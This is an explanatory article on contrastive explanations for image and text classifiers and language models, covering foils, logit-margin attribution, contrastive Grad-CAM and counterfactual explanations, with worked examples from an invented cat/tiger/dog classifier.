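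Different counterfactuals can lead to the same foil, and some lead to none. Removing the sofa and strengthening the stripes lead to the same foil, while removing the whiskers and fur leads to no foil, because the label stays "cat". A designer who treats foils and counterfactuals as the same thing could easily respond to a user's "why not tiger?" with an altered image that the classifier labels "dog", which shows a way to change the label but doesn't answer the question.

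### Does every explanation need a foil?

Some foils make no sense. In a dialogue Miller imagined between a user and the arthropod program, the user points out that an octopus can also have eight legs and asks why the program didn't choose octopus. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods. No feature of the picture could have led to that label, so the program has no difference in features to cite.

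Lipton required the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. In 1994, Eric Barnes proposed the stricter condition that both must be possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. Spider and beetle meet this condition because the same program can output either, but octopus does not because the program cannot output it. The condition is easy to apply to classifiers because the list of classes fixes the possible outcomes in advance.

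A more basic objection is that contrastive questions might reduce to plain ones. Gijsbers reviews several proposals for reducing them. Dennis Temple and John Carroll treat "P rather than Q" as "P, and not Q", and explain each half separately. David-Hillel Ruben adds that P must be relevant to Q's not happening, for example by preventing Q. Michael Strevens combines an ordinary causal explanation of P with a model of how Q would most likely have come about. In all of these proposals, explaining P is part of explaining the contrast.

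Lipton replied that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. He went to see the play *Jumpers* one night when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Carroll insists that this taste does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the case of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This might explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

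This reply does not refute Christopher Hitchcock's version of the reduction. He takes "why P rather than Q?" to mean "why P, given that either P or Q happened?". In the *Jumpers* example, we then take as given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, and his taste is enough to determine which one.

On the other side, Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argue that a person can ask why a sample of copper burned green without having any other colour in mind. A defender of contrasts can reply that the alternative is that it did not burn green. Ruben calls this "a tedious pleonasm", and Gijsbers agrees that such a contrast adds nothing to the question, because it excludes nothing. Van Bouwel and Weber also accept why-questions without a contrast. They think people ask these out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something unexpected happens.

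Gijsbers concludes that the dispute is mostly about words. A contrastive explanation is part of a full explanation, which would cover every way an event might not have happened. Nobody can give a full explanation of an everyday event, because it would include the event's entire causal history.

This last step is less convincing for a classifier, because an engineer can record every multiplication between the pixels and the label. That record is complete from input to output, though it wouldn't explain how training produced the weights. But the user lacks a way to find the relevant part. Lipton imagines God supplying a complete explanation of why a car is belching black smoke. It may not help the owner, because many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to point to the fault.

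Miller draws a similar lesson for explainable AI. He argues that displaying a whole chain of causes doesn't amount to an explanation, and that most users couldn't interpret it. He also claims that people request only contrastive explanations, but his evidence doesn't establish this. The robot experiment shows that people focus on distinguishing features when they explain a category, which doesn't mean that every question has a foil. If many questions have one, though, choosing the foil is still a practical problem.

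### Choosing the foil

A user who asks "why cat?" has usually not said what the alternative, or foil, is. Using "not cat" as the foil doesn't solve the problem. Lipton showed that explaining why P rather than not-P amounts to giving all the causes of P, and in a classifier with 1,000 classes, "not cat" covers 999 alternatives.

The simplest way to learn which alternative, or foil, the user has in mind is to ask. With three classes, the screen could show buttons for the two that weren't predicted, tiger and dog. Miller notes that the foil also reveals which part of the model the user doesn't understand, so asking is worthwhile even when the designer could guess the answer. He adds that getting the foil from the user may be difficult or even infeasible in some applications. A user who doesn't know the list of classes may also name something that isn't on it, like the octopus.

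Another option is to use the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability, as the foil. For the tabby this is tiger, with 0.11 against 0.07 for dog. This needs no input from the user and compares the prediction with its closest competitor. But the runner-up is determined by the classifier's scores and may not be the foil the user had in mind. If the classes include many breeds of cat, the runner-up to one breed may well be another, which doesn't help a user who thought the picture showed a fox.

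A designer can also try to predict what outcome the user expected and use it as the foil, on the theory that people ask for explanations when something surprises them. Miller suggests inferring the expected outcome from what would have been normal in the situation, or from gestures and eye movements. Some experimenters have predicted the user's own answer and used that as the foil. A wrong prediction is harder to notice than a wrong runner-up, unless the explanation names its foil. For example, a user who was thinking of a dog and reads "Cat rather than tiger, because of the sofa" can see the mismatch and ask again.

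Leaving out the foil can make a true answer useless without anyone noticing. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason to do either. Similarly, the fur, whiskers and claws on Gunning's slide don't help a user who was thinking of a tiger, because tigers have them too.

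## Explaining the difference between two classes' scores

Once a user has named a foil, as in "why cat rather than tiger?", subtracting each feature's contribution to the tiger logit from its contribution to the cat logit shows which features put cat ahead. Many common explanation methods explain only the winning class's logit, which can mislead a user even when every number is correct.

### Why one logit is not enough

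The tabby's cat logit gets 3.0 from whiskers and fur, 2.0 from the sofa, and 0.5 from stripes. Anyone who takes this breakdown as an explanation of the label will conclude that whiskers and fur mattered most.

Now add 2 to the whiskers-and-fur weight of every class. The tabby has a strength of 2 for that feature, so all three logits rise by 4:

| | Cat | Tiger | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of whiskers and fur, before | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
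| Contribution of whiskers and fur, after | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Logit, before | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Logit, after | 9.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Probability, before and after | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Whiskers and fur now make up 74 per cent of the cat logit instead of 55 per cent, but the probabilities have not changed. They would not change for any other photograph either, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 2 from the original weights would also leave the probabilities unchanged, but the contribution to the cat logit would then be −1.0, as if whiskers were evidence against a cat.

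Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use this argument against explanations of a single class. The argument also holds when the added amount is more complicated. Many attribution methods for deep networks start from the gradient of a logit, which is the rate at which the logit changes when an input changes slightly. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding any single function of the input to all the logits can change those gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

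*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how someone could deliberately change an image classifier so that every logit depends strongly on the units at one corner of a late layer. The probabilities stay the same, but a heatmap drawn from the logits can change radically.

The single-logit attribution of 7.0 is correct for the altered classifier's cat logit, but the user asked about the label. The label depends on which logit is largest, so a contribution that raises all of them equally has no effect on it.

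### Dividing the margin

The logit margin is the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil. For the tabby it is 2.0 against tiger and 2.5 against dog, and it divides among the features as follows:

| Feature | Cat minus tiger | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers and fur | 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 | 3.0 − 1.0 = +2.0 |
| Stripes | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 |
| Sofa | 2.0 − (−1.0) = +3.0 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 |
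| Margin | +2.0 | +2.5 |

The classifier chose cat rather than tiger because of the sofa and despite the stripes. It chose cat rather than dog mainly because of the whiskers and fur, and the sofa had no effect. The single-logit attribution ranked whiskers and fur first, which is the right answer for a user comparing cat with dog but not for one comparing cat with tiger.

Adding 2 to every whiskers-and-fur weight doesn't change this table, because anything that all the classes share cancels in the subtraction. The first entry becomes 7.0 − 7.0, which is still 0, and the entry for dog becomes 7.0 − 5.0, which is still 2.0.

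Each feature multiplies the ratio of the cat probability to the tiger probability by e raised to the feature's contribution. The sofa multiplies it by e³, about 20, and the stripes by e⁻¹, about 0.37.

For the striped blanket that also scored "cat, 82 per cent", cat has the same margin of 2.0 over tiger, but this margin is the sum of −4.0 from stripes and +6.0 from the sofa.

A feature with a zero in the table can still affect the classifier's scores. Whiskers and fur add 3.0 to both the cat and tiger scores, so the difference is zero, but they matter a good deal in explaining why the label was a feline at all.

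Two-class classifiers often avoid the problem because engineers can build them with a single output that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Wang and Wang prove that training such a classifier by gradient descent, the standard method, is equivalent to training one with two logits and taking their difference. An explanation of the single output is therefore already contrastive. The problem arises when each class has its own logit.

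### Several foils at once

If the user hasn't named a foil, the explanation can compare the fact with all the other classes together. Wang and Wang discuss three ways of doing this, which differ in what they subtract from a feature's contribution to the fact:

- The mean contrast subtracts the average of the feature's contributions to all the other classes.
- The maximum contrast subtracts its contribution to the runner-up only.
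- The weighted contrast, their own proposal, subtracts a weighted average, in which likelier classes count for more.

The weight α of each other class is its softmax probability when the fact is left out of the list. For the tabby, tiger and dog have exponentials of 33.1 and 20.1, so tiger gets a weight of 33.1 / 53.2 = 0.62 and dog gets 0.38. The weighted contrast for whiskers and fur is then

3.0 − (0.62 × 3.0 + 0.38 × 1.0) = 0.76

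The table gives all the results, next to the single-logit attribution.

| Feature | Cat logit alone | Mean contrast | Maximum contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers and fur | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Stripes | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.0 | −0.43 |
| Sofa | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.87 |

Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves all three contrasts unchanged, because the weights on the subtracted scores always add up to one. All three also show that the sofa helped cat the most and that the stripes hurt it.

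The weighted contrast looks the most complicated, but it is the easiest to compute in a real network, because it is proportional to the gradient of the softmax probability. The proof takes three steps:

1. When the cat logit rises slightly, the cat probability p(cat) rises at a rate of p(cat) × (1 − p(cat)). When the logit of another class s rises, p(cat) falls at a rate of p(cat) × p(s).
2. Raising a feature's strength raises each logit at a rate equal to that class's weight w for the feature. The combined effect on p(cat) is p(cat) × (1 − p(cat)) × w(cat), minus p(cat) × p(s) × w(s) for every other class.
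3. Taking out the common factor p(cat) × (1 − p(cat)) leaves w(cat) minus the sum of p(s) / (1 − p(cat)) × w(s). The fraction p(s) / (1 − p(cat)) is class s's share of the probability that cat doesn't have, which is exactly α.

Multiplying each weight by the feature's strength gives the feature's contribution, which is the weighted contrast apart from the common factor. For the tabby, that factor is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15. It is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect their relative importance.

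In practice, an engineer only has to start the gradient calculation from the probability instead of the logit. Wang and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which of the two they explained. Classifiers written in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually leave out the softmax step, so methods designed to explain a probability often end up explaining a logit.

The other two contrasts lose information when there are many classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the mean contrast gives each of the 199 other species the same tiny weight, and their positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so its heatmaps were almost the same as the ordinary ones. The maximum contrast ignores every class after the runner-up. In one photograph, the bird's head counted towards both the top-ranked species, the groove-billed ani, and the third-ranked, the shiny cowbird, but more towards the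 cowbird. The weighted contrast showed this, but the maximum contrast did not.

But a weighted average is a poor answer when the user asks about one particular foil, and plain subtraction is better. A user who asks "why cat rather than dog?" and sees 1.87 for the sofa will think the sofa was decisive, although it contributes nothing to the margin between cat and dog.

### A test on photographs of birds

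The late features of a real network have no names, so most methods attribute the output to places in the photograph instead and draw the result as a heatmap. One of the most popular is Grad-CAM, which works on convolutional networks. These networks scan small filters across the picture, and their late layers still record roughly where each feature occurs. Grad-CAM has three steps:

1. It takes the last convolutional layer's output, which is a stack of small grids, one for each late feature. A grid holds the strength of its feature in each part of the picture.
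2. It computes the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to every cell, and averages these over each grid to get one weight per grid.
3. It adds up the grids using these weights and stretches the result to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM normally discards negative values at the end. Wang and Wang keep them, because they mark the places that count against the class. Their contrastive version differs only in the second step, which uses the gradient of the probability.

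In one example, the network gave a photograph a 73 per cent probability of being a northern fulmar and a 22 per cent probability of being a black-footed albatross. The ordinary maps for both species highlighted the bird. Blurring everything the ordinary albatross map marked as negative should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell below 5 per cent. Blurring everything the contrastive map marked as negative instead raised it to 84 per cent.

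The invented classifier is a small example of why this can happen. All three of the tabby's features contribute positively to the cat logit, so an attribution for that logit alone doesn't show which feature to remove to favor cat. In the contrast with tiger, the stripes' contribution is negative. Without the stripes, the logits would be 5.0 for cat and 2.0 for tiger, and cat's share of the two classes' combined probability would rise from 0.88 to 0.95.

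Wang and Wang ran the blurring test on the 200 bird species of the CUB-200 dataset, using VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They included only photographs in which the second-ranked species had a probability above 10 per cent. The score was the second-ranked species' share of the top two species' combined probability, which averaged 0.290 before any blurring. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the test with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), and their score before blurring was 0.288.

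| What stayed unblurred | Ordinary map | Contrastive map | Ordinary map, repeat | Contrastive map, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features marked as favouring the second-ranked species | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Features marked as counting against it | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With the contrastive maps, the second-ranked species usually overtook the first when only its favourable features remained, and fell further behind when only its unfavourable features remained. With the ordinary maps, the two cases gave nearly the same result. In the original experiment, keeping the features that supposedly counted against the species helped it slightly more than keeping those in its favour. Presumably, blurring a large part of any photograph narrows the gap between the two species. Contrastive maps also did better on aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Keeping the favourable features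 raised the second-ranked class's share to between 0.81 and 0.89, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 with ordinary maps.

In a second experiment, which used no heatmaps, Wang and Wang tested nine networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel very slightly in the direction given by a gradient for the target class. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit but didn't reliably raise the class's probability or the network's accuracy. Following the weighted contrast raised both the most. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the general pattern, after finding that the paper's formula for limiting the changes was wrong and that the limit actually used was three times the stated one.

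The heatmaps in the repeat looked different from the published ones, with much larger negative areas, perhaps because Wang and Wang hadn't described how they drew them. Grad-CAM maps were mostly nonsense for Vision Transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches and mix information between distant patches from the first layer. A method designed for such networks worked better, and its contrastive version added detail when two classes were close, as with pad thai and rice.

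The advantage also shrinks when one class dominates. Among photographs in which the second-ranked species had less than 10 per cent, the top species' average share was 0.985. Keeping only its favourable features left the share at 0.981 with ordinary maps and 0.979 with contrastive ones. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the subtracted contributions of many unlikely classes tend to cancel out. The tabby's tiger probability was 0.11, so many everyday questions would fall near or below that 10 per cent cutoff. A user can still ask about a specific foil in such cases, for example when a classifier is confidently wrong and the user knows the correct label.

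Eriksson and colleagues also call the test results "very expected", because the test measures probabilities and a map computed from the probability should therefore beat one computed from the logit. They note that others had already used gradients of the probability, so they see the main contribution as showing what those gradients mean. This is a fair criticism of the novelty but not of the finding, since changes in the label's probability are a reasonable thing to measure if the question is about the label.

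A more serious limit, which Wang and Wang concede, is that their explanations are still only heatmaps. A heatmap can show that the bird's head counted towards one species over another, but the user has to guess whether the reason was the head's colour, the beak's shape or something else in the same place.

### Other ways to include the foil

In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) make a contrastive heatmap using back-propagation, a step from training. During training, a program computes the loss for the correct label, then works backwards through the network to find how each part should change. Prabhushankar and colleagues run this step on a trained network as if the foil were the correct label. They use the resulting gradients in Grad-CAM's second step and leave the network unchanged.

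With the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, the method gives that label's weighted contrasts with the signs reversed, each multiplied by the total probability of the other classes. Treating "tiger" as the correct label for the tabby, where that total is 0.89, gives −0.13 for whiskers and fur, −0.92 for stripes and +2.67 for the sofa. These values are close to the cat-minus-tiger values of 0, −1 and +3 because cat has most of the 0.89.

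For a photograph of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird's body. To explain why the label was spoonbill rather than flamingo, the contrastive version highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. The method also works for networks that output a number. One network gave a distorted picture of a lighthouse a quality score of 0.58. The map for "why not 0.75?" highlighted distortion in the lighthouse, and the map for "why not 1?" also highlighted the cliff and parts of the sky.

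Most foils were uninformative. A photograph that ImageNet networks label "bull mastiff" has 999 possible foils, and for most of them, including golf ball and minibus, the map highlighted the dog's face. The map was more specific only when the foil was a similar breed, such as the boxer, for which it highlighted the snout. The paper's evidence consists of example images, so it doesn't show how often the maps are right.

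In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (2023), Xie, Li and colleagues use the fact that only some foils are worth comparing. For one photograph they describe, a network's top five labels were cello, acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar. Cello and violin were competing labels for an object on the right, and the other three were competing labels for an object on the left. Contrasting cello with all four other labels at once mixes up where the cello is and what makes it a cello.

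Their method separates these questions. It first runs the network on many training pictures and groups labels that often appear together near the top. It then draws one map to contrast the groups, and a map for each label to contrast it with the rest of its group. In the example, the first stage separated the two sides of the picture. In the second, the bottom of the instrument's body favoured cello over violin, while the middle of the strings favoured violin. (Some groups contain objects that simply appear together, such as a computer mouse and a keyboard, and for these the second stage finds each object instead of telling two similar ones apart.)

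Xie and colleagues tested faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, by deleting the pixels that a map ranked highest. If the map faithfully contrasts cello with violin, deleting those pixels should lower the cello probability and raise the violin probability. They combined the two probabilities into a score, P(cello) × (1 − P(violin)), which should fall quickly, leaving a small area under its curve. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs on the ResNet50 network, the average area was 0.0058 for two-stage Grad-CAM maps and 0.0075 for ordinary ones.

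They also asked people to match two unlabelled heatmaps to two labels. Students with machine-learning experience were right 83 per cent of the time with two-stage maps and 45 per cent with ordinary maps. Students without that experience were right 75 and 40 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the ordinary maps did not help with this task. Each figure comes from about 20 participants, and matching maps to labels is easier than judging whether a label is correct.

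The same subtraction works for text classifiers. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) give the example of a biography that lists the specialty "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery". The word "surgery" could help explain why a classifier chose dentist rather than accountant, but it can hardly explain why the classifier chose dentist rather than surgeon. The word "oral" is more useful for explaining that second choice.

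Their method treats the late features of a text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's weights gives a direction in that space, and the position along it determines the margin. Projecting the point onto the direction discards everything else. For cat and tiger in the invented classifier, the weight differences are 0 for whiskers and fur, −1 for stripes and 1.5 for the sofa. The projection turns the tabby's strengths of 2, 1 and 2 into 0, −0.62 and 0.92. The margin is still exactly 2.0, but the whiskers and fur have gone. (No photograph has a negative amount of stripes. The projected point is only a tool for calculation.)

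Jacovi and colleagues measure a word's contribution by hiding it and recording how much the predicted class's share of the two classes' combined probability changes. They applied this to a classifier that assigned biographies to 27 professions. When it predicted "paralegal", hiding names and pronouns lowered paralegal's share against attorney by 10.5 percentage points on average, against accountant by 1.2 points and against composer by 0.02. In the data, 9 per cent of the paralegals and 62 per cent of the attorneys were men. The classifier was apparently using gender to separate two similar jobs, and an explanation that didn't compare paralegal with attorney could easily have hidden this.

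### Choosing among next words

A language model is also a kind of classifier. At each step it gives a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary of tens of thousands, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. An explanation of a single token's logit has to account for everything that ruled out all the other tokens, including grammar, tense and meaning.

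Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually puts the most weight on the last word, "from". That word explains the "-ing" ending, but not why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". With "crying" as the foil, the attribution shifts to "dog", and with "walking" it shifts to "stop".

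One of their methods erases an input word and measures what happens to the margin. If q is the model's output for a token, the contribution of an input word is

(q(target) − q(target without the word)) − (q(foil) − q(foil without the word))

When q is a logit, this is the same subtraction as before. Erasing the sofa lowers the tabby's cat logit by 2.0 and raises its tiger logit by 1.0, which gives 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. Erasure requires a new run of the model for every word, so they also offer versions that need less computation, based on the gradient of the difference.

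They tested these methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the incorrect "Many teenagers were helping herself". The grammatical evidence for "themselves" is "teenagers", so a good explanation should rank that word highly. Contrastive attributions generally did this better than ordinary ones for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and the ordinary ones didn't always do better than random numbers. The improvement tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. However, the test assumes that the models used the evidence a grammarian would, so an attribution that correctly showed a model relying on something else would score badly.

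More recent work has moved from short sentences to long answers, where finding a foil is harder. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined failures of small language models on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. Four language models proposed which token was the error, and people checked the proposals. An alternative counted only if swapping it in led to a correct answer and its logit was more than 1 point below the wrong token's.

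Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair in 41 per cent of the failures on mathematics problems, and in only 17 to 21 per cent of those on coding, following instructions and tasks that require a model to act over many steps. They would have found more with looser rules. But many long answers probably don't fail at a single word, so "why this word rather than that one?" is the wrong question for those answers. They also report that, even for the pairs they found, the attributions were informative in some cases but not all.

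A language model's own earlier output can also make its predictions harder to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) discusses a model that has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir". Attributing "noir" to the French words is correct as an account of the next-token prediction, because the model did use them, but the word's meaning came from the English word "black" in the prompt. Naming a foil should help separate these influences. The three French words shouldn't matter much if the foil is "blanc" (white), but the masculine noun "chien" should matter a great deal if the foil is the feminine "noire".

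### Testing whether a map depends on the class

A simple check for any heatmap method is to compare its maps for two different classes in the same picture. Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *CASE*. They took up to 1,000 photographs per network, kept those that the network labelled correctly, and drew one map for the top-ranked class and one for the runner-up. They compared the 5 per cent of pixels that each map ranked highest. A method passed if the typical overlap was significantly below half. This standard is lenient, because two unrelated maps would share only about 5 per cent of those pixels.

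| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE (contrastive) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The five existing methods failed in 10 of 20 combinations. In some published examples, the maps are nearly identical even for classes as different as "electric guitar" and "stage". But the results depend heavily on which layer the map comes from. The DenseNet results used the network's last convolutional layer, and when Williamson and colleagues switched to the normalisation layer after it, only ScoreCAM and CASE passed.

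Maps for two labels can overlap for good reason. If the top two labels are both dog breeds, the evidence for each is in the dog, so maps meant only to locate that evidence should highlight the same place. Low overlap doesn't establish faithfulness either, because two random maps would pass the test easily. Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. CASE did about as well as the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet, and better than two of them on ConvNeXt. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM caused larger falls (0.154 and 0.147) than CASE did (0.132). Removing features that two classes share can lower confidence more than removing the features that separate them.

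CASE averages the gradients of the classes the network most often confuses with the target, then removes from the target's gradient only the part that points in the same direction as this average, rather than subtracting one class's contributions from another's. In the invented classifier, with tiger as the only confusable class, the tabby's values would be 1.42 for whiskers and fur, −0.29 for stripes and 2.53 for the sofa, before the method discards negative values. Whiskers and fur keep a sizeable contribution although they don't favour cat over tiger. Adding 2 to every class's whiskers-and-fur weight leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the three values to 1.07, −0.77 and 2.85. A method can therefore pass the class-sensitivity test and still give different explanations for two classifiers with identical probabilities.

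## Changing the image until the answer changes

Subtracting the tiger logit from the cat logit shows that the sofa put cat ahead. A counterfactual explanation shows how much weaker the sofa signal would have to be for the label to change. In the invented classifier, cat leads tiger by 1.5 times the sofa strength minus the stripe strength. The tabby's stripes have a strength of 1, so the lead vanishes when the sofa strength falls from 2 to two thirds. Below that the label is "tiger", although nothing about the animal has changed. Unlike the score "cat, 82 per cent", this gives a user a good reason to distrust the label.

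Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. She can understand this and act on it without knowing how the model works.

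### Searching for the smallest change

Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. The search that Wachter and colleagues describe keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Given an original input x and a target output y′, it looks for the new input x′ that solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term is zero only if the new input produces the target output, and the second grows as the input changes more. λ sets the weight of the first term. In practice, the program solves for x′ with a low λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

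For the tabby, let f be the margin of cat over tiger, which starts at 2.0, and let the target be −0.1, just on the tiger side. Let d be the total change in the feature strengths. With λ = 1, the search stops at a sofa strength of 0.82, where cat is still ahead by 0.23, because closing the remaining gap would increase d by more than it would reduce the penalty for missing the target. With λ = 10, the search reaches a sofa strength of 0.62, and the label becomes "tiger".

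The result depends heavily on how d measures distance. Each change in this table gives cat and tiger equal scores, and going slightly further changes the label to "tiger".

| Change to the tabby | Total change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa from 2 to 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Stripes from 1 to 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sofa from 2 to 1.08 and stripes from 1 to 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.11 |

The total change is smallest when only the sofa changes. Minimising straight-line distance instead tends to produce small changes to several features. Wachter and colleagues prefer to minimise the total change because doing so tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to communicate.

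They also divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature normally varies, so that changes to highly variable features count less. If this deviation were 1 for sofas and 2 for stripes, the scaled changes would be 1.33 for the sofa and 1.00 for the stripes. The explanation would then be about stripes, although the classifier and the photograph haven't changed.

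The size of the change doesn't show whether the photograph contains a cat, either. The photograph of a striped blanket, with no cat in it, that also scored "cat, 82 per cent" has the same margin over tiger, so its sofa strength must fall by the same 1.33, from 4 to 2.67, to change the answer. In both cases, the user learns that the classifier relies on sofas.

### What must be present and what must be absent

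A related approach identifies which parts of an image must be present, and which must be absent, for the classifier to give its label. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) credit Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) with a method that finds the smallest such regions. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the label. A pertinent negative is something absent from the input that would change the label if it were added.

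No single feature of the tabby image is enough for "cat". Whiskers and fur alone leave cat and tiger tied, the sofa alone leaves cat and dog tied, and the stripes alone give "tiger". The sofa with either of the other features gives "cat", but whiskers, fur and stripes without the sofa give "tiger", so every pertinent positive includes the sofa. Strong stripes are a pertinent negative because adding more than 2 to the stripe strength changes the label to "tiger".

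Someone who asks why the label wasn't "tiger" is more likely to need a pertinent negative than a pertinent positive, because the obvious difference is something the cat lacks.

Removing a feature from a table only requires setting its strength to zero, but removing a sofa from a photograph requires filling the space it occupied with something else.

### Changes that nobody can see

Applying the search directly to pixels tends to produce useless explanations. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers had already studied this search under the name "adversarial perturbations". These are small changes to an image, often too faint to see, that make a classifier change its label. DeepFool, a well-known program for making them, looks for the smallest such change. For the tabby, the result could be a picture that looks identical to the original but gets the label "tiger".

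This can happen because the effects of many tiny changes add up. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that the classifier is a single weighted sum and that, for each number, the cat and tiger weights differ by only 0.001. Moving every number one step up or down, whichever favours tiger, reduces cat's margin by 3.07, which is more than the tabby's margin of 2.0. Nobody would notice the change to the picture. Moving one number through its whole range would reduce the margin by at most 0.255.

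Such a picture shows that the label depends on patterns people can't see. But it doesn't explain why the label is "cat" rather than "tiger", because it doesn't identify any property that distinguishes the two animals, and a different invisible pattern might produce "dog".

The sofa counterfactual has the same weakness. A user can change the sofa strength only by supplying another photograph. An invisible pattern in that photograph might lower the measured strength to 0.6 while the sofa remains clearly visible.

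According to Wachter and colleagues, the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original, and that more research was needed before counterfactuals could be reliable explanations for images. One way to stay closer to real images is to take the replacement parts from a real photograph.

### Swapping patches between two photographs

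The method of Goyal and colleagues uses a query image, the photograph to be explained, and a distractor image, a photograph that the network labels as the foil. It searches for the smallest set of patches in the query that can be replaced with patches from the distractor to change the query's label to the foil.

The swaps take place inside the network. In their experiments on bird species, the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with 512 late features in every cell. The search works as follows:

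1. Run both photographs through the network as far as this layer, which gives two grids of 49 cells.
2. Replace one cell of the query's grid with one cell of the distractor's, run the rest of the network, and record the foil's probability.
3. Repeat this for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, and keep the swap that gives the foil the highest probability.
4. Search again without the cells already used, and continue until the foil overtakes the original label.
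5. Mark the chosen regions on both photographs.

In symbols, the edited grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

where f(I) and f(I′) are the query's and distractor's grids. P rearranges the distractor's cells, and a contains a 1 for each query cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The symbol ∘ means that the multiplication applies cell by cell.

Choosing one swap at a time doesn't guarantee the fewest swaps, but testing every combination would take too long. Even for two swaps there are about 2.8 million combinations. Goyal and colleagues also tried a faster, gradient-based version, which found the same swap as the full search in about 80 per cent of cases.

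The invented classifier can illustrate the idea if we swap whole features instead of cells. The distractor is the earlier photograph of a tiger on grass. Replacing the tabby's sofa strength with the distractor's gives a tiger probability of 0.72, while replacing its stripe strength gives 0.49. The search therefore picks the sofa, and the label changes after one swap.

For handwritten digits, the label changed after an average of 2.67 swaps. Photos of birds needed more, with an average of 7.4 when the foil was a random species and 5.3 when it was a species with similar attributes. In one digit example, the search replaced blank background with the left-hand stroke of a 4, which made "4" more likely. The missing stroke is close to a pertinent negative.

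Individually, the chosen regions were usually sensible, and in both photographs 97 per cent of them lay on the bird. The search picked the same region of the query 78 per cent of the time when the distractor photograph changed but the foil species didn't, and 42 per cent of the time when the foil species changed. The choice therefore depended more on the foil species than on the particular photograph used.

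The method can also help to find the cause of a mistake. When the network labelled a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird", the search with the correct species as the foil copied over the red wing spot, which was hard to see in the original. (Goyal and colleagues also used these images to teach people to recognise birds.)

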